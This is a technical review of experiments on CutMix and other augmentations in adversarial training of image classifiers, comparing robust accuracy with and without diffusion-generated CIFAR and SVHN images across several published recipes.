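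The averaging rate has the best evidence of these choices, again on the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, without averaging, the best checkpoint with CutMix was about as robust as the best with pad-and-crop. The 3-point gain appeared only with averaging, and CutMix did best at τ = 0.999. Code that omits averaging or implements it incorrectly would probably show no benefit from CutMix, even if the patches were correct. This may explain why CutMix did not help in Huang and colleagues' experiment or in Addepalli and colleagues' first attempt.

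Rebuffi et al. and Pang et al. both used τ = 0.995 with generated images, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates. That is about 205,000 images at a batch size of 1,024 but only 102,000 at 512. Neither group tested other values with generated images.

The recipes use the same learning rate values but different schedules. Rebuffi and colleagues multiply a base rate of 0.1 by the batch size divided by 256, which gives 0.4 for batches of 1,024 and 0.2 for batches of 512. The imrahulr command and Pang and colleagues use the same values. But the preprint's rate falls steadily to zero along a cosine curve, whereas Pang and colleagues describe a cyclic schedule, which normally raises the rate before lowering it.

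The shape of the learning-rate schedule could affect CutMix because much of its benefit on the original images came after the learning rate dropped tenfold, when pad-and-crop began to overfit and CutMix did not. A cosine schedule has no such drop and spends less time at a low rate. Rebuffi and colleagues report using the sudden drop for the original images and a cosine schedule for added data, although some of their training curves with added data also show a sudden drop. The preprint does not compare the two schedules for CutMix.

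## Six augmentations compared with one million EDM images

In early 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and one million EDM images with each of six augmentations, keeping the code and other settings fixed. The work on DDPM images had lacked such a controlled comparison. Pad-and-crop reached 63.35% robust accuracy, and none of the other five methods beat it. CutMix, which had gained about 3 points on the original images alone, came last with 62.81%.

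### The set-up

The training recipe was TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack. Each run lasted 400 epochs with batches of 512 images, 30% of them original. The averaging rate τ was 0.995. Wang and colleagues built on Rade's PyTorch code and left CutMix out of their main recipe, as Pang and colleagues had.

The recipe also used label smoothing, which spreads a little of the correct class's weight equally over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, a dog label usually becomes 0.91 for dog and 0.01 for each other class.

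For early stopping, they set aside the first 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40-step PGD after every epoch and kept the network that did best. They then measured robust accuracy on the test images with AutoAttack.

The six augmentations were pad-and-crop, Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and the IDBH scheme of Li and Spratling. The description of the comparison does not give the patch sizes, the two RandAugment settings or whether IDBH was the weak or strong version.

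### Results

| Augmentation | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, change from pad-and-crop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 91.12% | 64.61% | 63.35% | |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 64.54% | 63.30% | −0.05 |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 64.41% | 63.24% | −0.11 |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 64.39% | 63.12% | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 64.07% | 62.86% | −0.49 |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 64.34% | 62.81% | −0.54 |

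Clean accuracy hardly differed among the six augmentations. The highest and lowest scores are 0.17 points apart, and five identical pad-and-crop runs varied by 0.15. Wang and colleagues note a slight advantage for Cutout and AutoAugment, but it is too small to distinguish from chance. CutMix had raised this network's clean accuracy with DDPM images, but with EDM images the accuracy was already above 91%, and CutMix did not raise it further.

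CutMix's deficit was 0.27 points under PGD and 0.54 under AutoAttack. It had also looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack in the DDPM experiments. AutoAugment lost about half a point under each attack.

### Which differences exceed chance

Wang and colleagues report that robust accuracy varied by ±0.12 points across five pad-and-crop runs. This is presumably a standard deviation, since they give the figure in a remark about standard deviations. If every augmentation varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.12 × √2, or about 0.17 points.

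By this measure, CutMix is 3.2 standard deviations below pad-and-crop and AutoAugment is 2.9 below. RandAugment is 1.4 below, which is suggestive at most. IDBH (0.6) and Cutout (0.3) are well within the noise. Wang and colleagues write that IDBH "also fails" with generated images, but its score shows only that it did not help. The result is compatible with a true gain of 0.2 points from IDBH, but not with a gain of a full point.

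The standard deviation of 0.12 is a rough estimate because it comes from only five runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.34, and at the upper end CutMix's deficit would be only 1.1 standard deviations. A t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, gives a 3% probability of a gap as large as CutMix's if there were no real effect, and 4.5% for one as large as AutoAugment's. With five augmentations in the comparison, the probability that at least one would differ from pad-and-crop by as much as CutMix did could be as high as 17%, even if none had a real effect.

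The five runs also measure only how much pad-and-crop varies. Ten CutMix runs by Rebuffi and colleagues on the original images had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, twice that of the five pad-and-crop runs. If CutMix varied that much with EDM images too, its deficit would be 2.0 standard deviations.

It is also unclear whether the pad-and-crop row reports a single run or a five-run average. Its clean and robust scores match the five-run averages to the hundredth of a point, so it may be an average. In that case, the noise in each comparison would be smaller, about 0.13 points, and CutMix would be 4 standard deviations below pad-and-crop. But elsewhere the paper lists the same 63.35% with a best epoch of 394, which suggests a single run.

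The choice of checkpoint also affects the score. In that run, the network from the last epoch scored 63.50%, 0.15 points above the checkpoint chosen by early stopping. This difference is larger than the deficits of Cutout and IDBH.

All five alternatives scored below pad-and-crop, by 0.28 points on average. If the six methods were equally good, pad-and-crop would still come first by chance one time in six. Most likely, CutMix and AutoAugment lowered this network's score by up to half a point, and the other three made little or no difference.

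Repeating every augmentation five times would have settled most of this, but the 20 missing runs would have taken about 19 days on four A100 GPUs. On that hardware, an epoch with a WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes at a larger batch size than the one used here, so a 400-epoch run would take about 23 hours.

### The same augmentations without generated images

*AROID*, a later paper by Li, Spratling and a third researcher, compares nearly the same augmentations on the original images alone. The researchers trained a WRN-34-10, slightly deeper than Wang's network, for 200 epochs with the plain 2017 adversarial loss. They used either pad-and-crop or one of the alternatives, and averaged three runs. The table shows the gains in *AROID* beside the changes that Wang and colleagues found, both in points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

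| Augmentation | Original images only: gain over pad-and-crop | Original images only: fall from best to last epoch | With one million EDM images: change from pad-and-crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | | 5.6 | |
| Cutout | +0.63 | 1.8 | −0.05 |
| CutMix | +1.12 | 3.5 | −0.54 |
| TrivialAugment | +1.60 | 0.6 | not tested |
| AutoAugment | +2.34 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| IDBH | +3.03 | 1.8 | −0.11 |

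On the original images, every alternative beat pad-and-crop and reduced robust overfitting. With EDM images, these gains disappeared. The two sets of runs also differ in network, loss, training length and weight averaging, so the generated images may not explain the whole change.

The gains in the first column also depend on a low baseline. Pad-and-crop scored 52.26% in *AROID*, but 53.42% on the same architecture in the earlier paper by Li and Spratling. Against the higher figure, Cutout and CutMix show no gain, IDBH's gain shrinks to 1.87 points, and AutoAugment's to 1.18 points.

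### Robust overfitting and the number of generated images

Augmentation reduces robust overfitting on the original images, and Wang and colleagues also measured how robust overfitting changes as the number of generated images grows. They trained the WRN-28-10 with pad-and-crop for 400 epochs, with zero to 50 million generated images, and compared the early-stopped checkpoint with the last one.

| Generated images | Uses of each generated image | Best epoch | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Change (points) |
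|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0.00 |
| 50 million | about 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

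The second column is calculated using a ratio of 0.3. At that ratio, a 400-epoch run draws 14 million generated images in total, so each image in a set of 50,000 is used 280 times. The ratio for these runs is inferred from the five-million row, whose robust accuracy matches a run at 0.3 elsewhere in the paper but not a run at 0.2.

Without generated images, the network performed best after 91 epochs and lost 9 points over the remaining 309. With 200,000 generated images it lost less than a point, and with 500,000 it lost nothing. The comparison of augmentations used one million generated images, twice the number that had eliminated this overfitting, so CutMix, AutoAugment and the other augmentations had no late decline to prevent.

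Every run with generated images used each original image about 120 times, so the original images do not explain the difference between these rows. The run with 50,000 generated images overfitted badly, while the run with a million did not overfit at all. The runs differed in the number of distinct generated images and how often they used each one.

Augmentation might still help when there are fewer generated images. With 100,000, pad-and-crop lost 5.43 points between its best and last checkpoints, a decline that a stronger augmentation might have slowed. Wang and colleagues compared augmentations only at a million images. Repeating the comparison at 100,000 would have tested directly whether the benefit of augmentation disappears along with the overfitting.

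Robust accuracy kept improving after overfitting ended. At the best epoch, it rose from 62.76% to 64.53% as the number of generated images grew from 500,000 to 50 million, although Wang and colleagues write that images beyond 500,000 bring no significant improvement. This 1.77-point rise is about ten times the noise in a difference between two runs. More distinct images therefore still helped a network that no longer overfitted, while more varied versions of the same million images did not. A possible reason is that augmented images mostly stay close to the image they came from, according to the nearest-neighbour measurements on DDPM images.

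### Capacity and the strength of the augmentations

As the number of generated images grew, the network's accuracy on its training images fell while its accuracy on test images rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that a WRN-28-10 is too small to make full use of the generated images, and they got their best results with a WRN-70-16. If a network already has trouble fitting its training images, an augmentation that makes them harder to fit does some harm and brings little benefit.

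In line with this, Li and Spratling found that the best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide on a ResNet-18 but only 8 on the much narrower WRN-34-1. Fitting a million extra images also takes capacity, so the best augmentation strength is probably lower with EDM images than without them. Wang and colleagues don't report tuning augmentation strength, so a milder CutMix or RandAugment might have matched pad-and-crop.

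The labels may also have put CutMix at a disadvantage. Take a picture that is three-quarters dog and one-quarter cat. After a smoothing of 0.1, its label is 0.685 dog, 0.235 cat and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes, so CutMix and label smoothing both make the target less certain. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 by testing five amounts of smoothing with pad-and-crop:

| Label smoothing | Clean | AutoAttack |
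|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.40% | 62.83% |
| 0.1 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 0.2 | 91.23% | 63.27% |
| 0.3 | 91.06% | 63.12% |
| 0.4 | 90.82% | 62.87% |

Too much smoothing lowered robust accuracy about as much as CutMix did. Unlike smoothing, CutMix gives the extra weight to a class that appears in the picture. But the best amount of smoothing for pad-and-crop may not be the best for CutMix, which might do better with none.

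These differences are small compared with those that came from the generated images. In the same set-up, replacing class-conditional EDM images with unconditional ones lowered robust accuracy by 0.90 points. Generating the images in 10 sampling steps instead of 20 lowered it to 62.81%, the same score as CutMix.

### Code or images

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results contradict earlier research and that the benefit of augmentation may depend on the implementation. Their comparison does not test whether it does, because it includes no CutMix run without generated images. Such a run would have shown whether CutMix gains 3 points in their code, as it had in DeepMind's. If it did, the EDM images would be the reason it stopped helping. Otherwise, the problem would be in the code or the training settings, and the result with EDM images would be weak evidence about CutMix in general.

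The pad-and-crop part of the pipeline reproduces DeepMind's results. Without generated images, Wang's best checkpoint scored 54.37%, and ten pad-and-crop models from Rebuffi and colleagues averaged 54.44%. This makes a general error in the training code unlikely, but a pad-and-crop run would not reveal an error specific to CutMix.

The contradiction is also smaller than it seems, because Rebuffi and colleagues found no gain from CutMix for this network at 8/255 with DDPM images either. DeepMind's gains with generated images came with a larger network, under the ℓ2 limit and on CIFAR-100, and the EDM comparison includes none of these settings.

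### Settings outside the comparison

CutMix added 0.62 points to a WRN-70-16 trained with DDPM images. Wang and colleagues reached 65.54% with the same architecture and a million EDM images, but they used only pad-and-crop. If the small network lost accuracy because it lacked capacity, CutMix would be most likely to help the large one.

**Longer training.** Doubling both the number of epochs and the batch size raised the pad-and-crop score from 63.35% to 63.96%, a larger change than any augmentation made. DeepMind had used this longer schedule for its CutMix models. It uses each generated image 28 times instead of 14. In the 400-epoch run with 500,000 generated images, 28 uses per image caused no overfitting, so the longer schedule would probably not have made augmentation much more useful.

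All six runs used one million generated images. Wang and colleagues trained their strongest models on 20 or 50 million, with pad-and-crop as the only augmentation.

Wang and colleagues used τ = 0.995 throughout, although CutMix had done best at τ = 0.999 on the original images. They also kept β at 5, a value they had chosen with pad-and-crop, but robust accuracy stayed within 0.24 points between β = 4 and β = 8.

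Wang and colleagues did not include TrivialAugment in their comparison. On the original images, it made the narrow WRN-34-1 less robust, but in *AROID* it gained 1.60 points on a network ten times as wide. It may still not help a WRN-28-10 trained with EDM images, because AutoAugment, which gained more on the wide network, lost half a point in Wang's comparison.

**The ℓ2 limit and CIFAR-100.** CutMix had helped a WRN-28-10 in both settings when training included DDPM images. Using pad-and-crop and a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues reached 79.98% under the ℓ2 limit and 35.65% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.69% and 32.06% for DDPM images with CutMix. Switching to EDM images therefore helped more than adding CutMix in both settings, but no runs in these settings combine the two.

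## Augmentation in the recipes with tens of millions of images

Wang and colleagues trained their most robust models on 20 or 50 million generated images, and Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind had already used 100 million. Neither group reports a run at that scale with any augmentation beyond pad-and-crop. Wang and colleagues chose pad-and-crop based on their comparison with one million images, and Gowal and colleagues do not name an augmentation for their training runs.

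The table lists both groups' large CIFAR-10 recipes at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AA+MT for the DDPM models and under AutoAttack for the EDM models.

| Recipe | Generated images | Network | Epochs | Augmentation | Alternatives tested? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | ResNet-18 | 2,000 | Not stated, probably pad-and-crop | No | 58.50% |
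| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | 2,000 | Not stated, probably pad-and-crop | No | 63.38% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | Not stated, probably pad-and-crop | No | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | Pad-and-crop | Only with 1 million images | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 1,600 | Pad-and-crop | Only with 1 million images | 67.17% |
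| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | Pad-and-crop | Only with 1 million images, on the WRN-28-10 | 70.69% |

### 100 million DDPM images

Robust accuracy rose by 2.65 points on the WRN-28-10 and 2.52 on the WRN-70-16 when Gowal and colleagues increased both the number of DDPM images, from one million to 100 million, and the training length, from 400 epochs to 2,000. Even the ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, a point higher than a WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix on the original images alone.

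The 66.10% model was almost certainly trained without CutMix, although the paper never says so. The paper lists the loss, optimiser, learning rate, attack, batch size and weight averaging used in training, but no augmentation. Its models trained on one million images also have the same scores that Rebuffi and colleagues reported in the preprint for training without CutMix. The only stated differences between the paper's one-million-image and 100-million-image models are the numbers of images and epochs.

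Wang and colleagues could mislead readers when they write that Gowal and colleagues found CutMix compatible with generated data. Neither the conference version of that paper nor the longer one includes a model trained with both, and CutMix appears only in an appendix table of nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues probably meant the preprint from the same group, which reports the combination.

A rough comparison of the preprint with the later paper suggests that CutMix recovered most of the gain in clean accuracy from using 100 times as many images, but at most a quarter of the gain in robust accuracy. With CutMix and a million DDPM images, the WRN-70-16 reached 88.54% clean accuracy and the WRN-28-10 reached 87.33%. With 100 million images and no CutMix, they reached 88.74% and 87.50%, and their robust accuracy was 1.90 and 2.65 points higher.

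Testing the combination on the ResNet-18 would have taken little compute. Gowal and colleagues report that 400 epochs on 32 TPU cores took 22 minutes for this network, 2.5 hours for the WRN-28-10 and 6 hours for the WRN-70-16. At the same speed, 2,000 epochs would take about 1.8, 12.5 and 30 hours. Their protocol trains two models per setting, so adding a CutMix version would have taken under 4 hours for the smallest network and about 60 for the largest.

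They may have seen little reason to try. In their conclusion, they describe the generated images as providing "a greater diversity of augmentations", which makes the images a substitute for hand-designed methods. Wang and colleagues similarly call generated images a learning-based form of data augmentation.

### 50 million EDM images

The WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million EDM images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. It was the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model above 90% clean and 70% robust without external data, though later models have passed its robust accuracy. The group did not apply CutMix, following Pang and colleagues, according to its results tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet.

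Better images accounted for much of the improvement over DeepMind's result. A WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs on one million EDM images scored 63.35%, almost the same as the 63.38% that DeepMind got with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of images, the length of training and the batch size.

They chose the augmentation, label smoothing strength and TRADES weight β using one million images, a WRN-28-10 and 400 epochs, then kept those choices for every larger CIFAR-10 run. They tested other settings with more images, varying the number of epochs with 20 million and the batch size with 5 million. In the batch-size test, robust accuracy rose steadily from 63.90% at 128 images per batch to 65.50% at 2,048.

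Of these choices, augmentation is the hardest to apply to other network sizes. With DDPM images at 8/255, CutMix had helped the WRN-70-16 but not the WRN-28-10, and Wang and colleagues compared augmentations only on the WRN-28-10.

Comparing separate tables in the paper does not isolate the effect of augmentation either. A WRN-28-10 scored 65.50% with 5 million images, a batch size of 2,048 and 400 epochs. With 20 million images and the same batch size and epochs, it scored 63.69%, 1.81 points lower despite the larger set. The paper does not comment on this difference, and the original-to-generated ratio or the learning rate may have differed. CutMix's deficit in the one-million comparison was only 0.54 points, so an effect of that size would be visible only between otherwise identical runs.

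### Longer training and repeated images

The large recipes also differ greatly from the small ones in how often the network trains on each image. The table shows the WRN-28-10 runs with 20 million EDM images, a batch size of 2,048 and a ratio of 0.2. The number of times each image is used is calculated from the ratio, which puts 10,000 original and 40,000 generated images in each epoch.

| Epochs | Uses of each generated image | Uses of each original image | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch |
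|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 80 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 1.6 | 160 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 240 | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 320 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 400 | 67.22% | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | 4.8 | 480 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

None of these runs shows robust overfitting. Without generated images, doubling the training time from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million images, the network kept improving until about 1,600 epochs. The remaining 800 epochs added only 0.17 points, about the size of chance variation between two runs.

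The generated images hardly repeat, but the network trains on each original image 480 times over 2,400 epochs. Pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border allows 81 crop positions, and flipping doubles that to 162 versions of each image. Each version therefore comes up about three times on average, although the attack changes it differently each time. The 400-epoch run without generated images used each original fewer times and overfitted badly, so heavy reuse of the originals appears harmless when they make up only a fifth of each batch.

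This leaves little overfitting for augmentation to prevent, even on the original images. Augmentation could still help in other ways, such as raising clean accuracy, as CutMix did with DDPM images. One option would be to apply CutMix only to the original images, which have reliable labels and which the network uses hundreds of times. Neither group reports trying this.

DeepMind's run repeated its generated images even less. The network processed 100 million images over 2,000 epochs, including originals. If 30% of each batch was original, as in the preprint, the network trained on at most 70 million of the 100 million generated images. Without repeated images to vary, augmentation only changes the kind of picture the network trains on.

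It is also unclear whether pad-and-crop, the default augmentation, helps the generated part of the batch, because neither group tested the large recipes without it. Its large benefit on the original images comes from runs that use each image hundreds of times. On a generated image that appears once, it mainly shifts the picture and often adds a black border, which real CIFAR-10 photographs do not have.

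Increasing the set from 20 million to 50 million images helped surprisingly little. At 1,600 epochs, the WRN-28-10 scored 67.14% with 20 million images and 67.17% with 50 million. Training for 1,600 epochs instead of 400 on the 20 million images added 3.45 points. The main benefit of a large set seems to be that it allows long training without overfitting, at least for a network of this size.

If so, augmentation might let researchers train longer on a smaller set. At a ratio of 0.3, a 1,600-epoch run on one million images would use each generated image 56 times. Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs began to overfit somewhere between 28 and 70 uses per image, so the 1,600-epoch run might overfit without CutMix or IDBH. Their longest reported CIFAR-10 run on one million images lasted 800 epochs and used pad-and-crop.

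### Where CutMix had been part of the best recipe

Wang and colleagues summarized the RobustBench leaders as of early 2023 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, and CIFAR-100, each with and without external data. CutMix was part of the leading recipe in at least four of these six categories. Without external data, the leaders under the ℓ2 limit (80.42%) and on CIFAR-100 (34.64%) were the WRN-70-16 models that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix and a million DDPM images. With external data, the CIFAR-10 leaders scored 66.58% at 8/255 and 82.32% under the ℓ2 limit. These scores are within 0.1 points of those Rebuffi and colleagues got with CutMix and external photographs, so the leaders are almost certainly their models.

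Wang and colleagues surpassed all six without CutMix. For each setting, the table compares the robust accuracy DeepMind gained by adding CutMix to one million DDPM images with the robust accuracy Wang and colleagues gained by moving from one million to 50 million EDM images, with longer training and larger batches.

| Setting | Network | Gain from CutMix, 1 million DDPM (points) | Gain from 1 to 50 million EDM (points) | Robust accuracy, 50 million EDM |
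|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 0.00 | 3.82 | 67.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 0.62 | 5.15 | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 1.32 | 3.65 | 83.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 2.07 | 3.70 | 84.86% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 1.25 | 3.18 | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 1.15 | 3.98 | 42.67% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 2.16 | 64.01% |

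The larger recipe gained more than CutMix had in every setting, so it took the lead without CutMix. CutMix might still have added to that gain, but Wang and colleagues did not compare augmentations under the ℓ2 limit or on CIFAR-100, where CutMix had helped both networks.

CIFAR-100 is probably the best place to look for a remaining benefit from augmentation, because it has only 500 original images per class, a tenth of the number in CIFAR-10. But replacing DDPM with EDM improved the generated images more on CIFAR-100, where the FID fell from 5.58 to 2.09, versus 3.28 to 1.82 on CIFAR-10. Better images might reduce the need for CutMix on CIFAR-100, as they may have done on CIFAR-10. Two runs with 50 million images, one with CutMix and one without, would measure how much of the benefit remains.

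### Tested choices and inherited ones

Wang and colleagues tested five alternatives to pad-and-crop and found no gain, but only for one small recipe. They extrapolated from that test when they used pad-and-crop for their 20- and 50-million-image models, and they adopted it by default for CIFAR-100, SVHN and the ℓ2 limit without a test. Gowal and colleagues also used pad-and-crop, but they had less reason to omit CutMix, since their own group had found that it improved the WRN-70-16 with DDPM images. They do not mention that result or explain why they left CutMix out.

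The available code also favours pad-and-crop. In the README of the *adversarial robustness* repository, DeepMind's researchers say they provide no PyTorch version of their training pipeline and suggest Rade's. Rade's recipe for DDPM images leaves out CutMix.

Running the missing test at full scale would take a lot of compute. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, a 1,600-epoch run of the WRN-28-10 takes about 92 hours on four A100 GPUs. They trained the much larger WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs on eight. They write that they lacked the resources to repeat each experiment and measure its variation, which also explains why they tuned most settings on smaller runs. A smaller test would train the WRN-28-10 on 20 million images for 800 epochs, at about 46 hours per run. It would show whether CutMix still lowers robust accuracy when the generated images barely repeat, but not whether a larger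 network can benefit from CutMix.

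## How far the experiments agree, and why they differ

On the original CIFAR-10 images, CutMix with weight averaging adds about 3 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. The experiments disagree about how much of that gain remains when training also uses generated images. They are easier to compare using two ratios, CutMix's gain divided by the gain from generated images and the fraction of CutMix's gain that remains when training uses both.

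### CutMix's gain as a share of the gain from generated images

At 8/255, CutMix alone improves robust accuracy by about half as much as a million DDPM images do, and about a fifth as much as the best EDM recipe. The gains in the table are relative to models trained on the original images with pad-and-crop, which scored 54.44% (WRN-28-10) and 57.14% (WRN-70-16). CutMix raised these scores by 3.06 and 2.93 points in 400 epochs.

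| Network | Generated images | Code | Epochs | Gain from generated images (points) | CutMix's gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | DeepMind | 400 or 800 | 6.29 | 49% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million, DDPM | DeepMind | 2,000 | 8.94 | 34% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | PyTorch | 400 | 8.91 | 34% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | PyTorch | 2,400 | 12.87 | 24% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | DeepMind | 400 or 800 | 6.44 | 45% |
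| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | PyTorch | 400 | 8.40 | 35% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | DeepMind | 2,000 | 8.96 | 33% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | PyTorch | 2,000 | 13.55 | 22% |

The rows for one million DDPM images give the fairest comparison, because the same group trained both sets of models with the same code. However, the batches with generated images were still twice as large.

The comparison with 100 million DDPM images also uses only DeepMind's code, but the models given those images trained five times as long as the CutMix models. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the averaged CutMix model was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have scored higher, and CutMix's share might have exceeded a third. The pad-and-crop baseline would probably not have benefited from longer training, since DeepMind's 2020 model reached 57.14% after 200 epochs and 57.17%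 when rerun with 400.

The EDM rows differ in code, label smoothing and test attack as well as in the images. The difference in code matters little for the WRN-28-10, because Wang and colleagues' run without generated images scored close to DeepMind's. They report no such run for the WRN-70-16, so the 22% depends on DeepMind's baseline.

CutMix recovers more of the DDPM gain in other settings. Under the ℓ2 limit, its gain is 74% of the DDPM gain on the small network and 57% on the large one. On CIFAR-100 it is 71% and 79%, but on SVHN only 12%. CutMix also raises clean accuracy more than DDPM images do. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it added 1.90 points on the small network and 1.96 on the large one, while DDPM images added 1.65 on both.

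### How much of CutMix's gain remains

The next table shows the gain in robust accuracy from CutMix under AA+MT, in percentage points, when training on the original images alone, on a mix with one million DDPM images, and on a mix with 500,000 external photographs. The gains are calculated from the results of Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Setting | Network | Original images | With DDPM images | Share remaining with DDPM | With external photographs |
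|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 0% | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 21% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 3.56 | 1.32 | 37% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 96% | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 93% | |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 2.62 | 1.35 | 52% | |
| SVHN, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 39% | |

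These shares are rough because each is one small difference divided by another. If either CIFAR-100 gain for the small network were off by 0.3 points, the 93% could be anywhere from 75% to 112%. On SVHN, both gains are close to the noise, so the 39% means little.

Generated images are more dependable than CutMix. Adding a million DDPM images to a model trained with CutMix raised robust accuracy in all seven rows, by 2.04 to 4.13 points, while adding CutMix to a model trained with DDPM images raised it by 0 to 2.07 points.

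Wang and colleagues tested CutMix with one million EDM images, and it lost 0.54 points. Their test is comparable to the first row because it used the same network and attack limit. They did not test the settings in the other rows.

None of the proposed explanations explains every result. Robust overfitting and network capacity together explain most of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, but the CIFAR-100 results do not follow the same pattern.

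### Robust overfitting and the shortage of data

CutMix and generated images may both help by preventing robust overfitting. Without generated images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 finished training with robust accuracy nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Adding 500,000 EDM images was enough to stop its test accuracy from falling late in training. If CutMix only prevents that fall, it should add nothing once there are enough generated images.

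This explanation fits the results for the WRN-28-10 at 8/255 with either DDPM or EDM images. It also fits the failure of the other four augmentations in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which limit overfitting in different ways. It does not obviously fit the ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 results, where CutMix still added more than a point.

Overfitting may have persisted in those settings. The large network has more capacity to memorise its training images, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 original images per class. The published training curves show DDPM images preventing overfitting only for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Curves for the ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 models trained without CutMix would help show whether those models overfit. If they do not, CutMix must help in some other way.

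Weight averaging improved even a network that did not overfit. CutMix could therefore still help by making successive versions of the network differ more, so that averaging them would correct more errors.

Theory also suggests that gains from less overfitting and gains from more data need not cancel out. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) describes their effects on the gap between training and test robustness as additive. The data part is of order

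T^q / n

where T is the number of training steps, n the number of training images and q a fixed exponent. More images shrink this part and longer training enlarges it. In the paper's experiments, a training algorithm designed to reduce overfitting still helped when training included extra pseudo-labelled images, by about 1 point with the plain adversarial loss. However, that algorithm changes how the network learns and leaves the images alone, so its gains may add to those from extra data more easily than CutMix's do.

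Augmentation and generated images may also both make up for a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) trained networks on nested subsets of three data sets, and found that reaching a given accuracy took far more images under attack than without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with much less data than robust accuracy. This agrees with DeepMind's later SVHN result, in which a million DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 4.07 points but clean accuracy by only 1.28.

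A shortage of data alone cannot explain why CutMix helped more in some experiments than in others. If it could, CutMix should help most where DDPM images leave the largest gap to real extra data. At 8/255, external photographs beat DDPM images by 2.32 points on the small network and 2.30 on the large one. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gaps were 2.71 and 2.73. Although these gaps are nearly equal, CutMix recovered none of the gap on the small network at 8/255, 0.62 points on the large one, and 1.32 and 2.07 points of the two ℓ2 gaps.

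Robust accuracy had not reached a ceiling despite the weak CutMix results, since Wang and colleagues raised it further with more images and longer training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal, which consistently improved robustness. They found that the representations and the generated images play complementary roles. Their method is not an augmentation, but it shows that a network trained on generated images can still gain from another source.

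### Network capacity

Rebuffi and colleagues argue that a small network cannot fit both generated and patched images at once. Wang and colleagues' training curves support part of this explanation. Without generated images, the WRN-28-10's training loss approached zero, so the network had spare capacity for harder images. As the generated set grew, the network's accuracy on the training images fell.

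Capacity explains why CutMix helped only the larger network at 8/255, both with DDPM images and with external photographs. Under the ℓ2 attack, CutMix helped both networks, and the larger one gained more. Capacity can also account for this if the ℓ2 attack, which changes the image much less overall, leaves the small network with capacity to spare.

On CIFAR-100, the small network kept 93% of its CutMix gain and the large one kept 52%, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Given the noise, the two networks may have kept similar shares, but that would not fit the explanation either.

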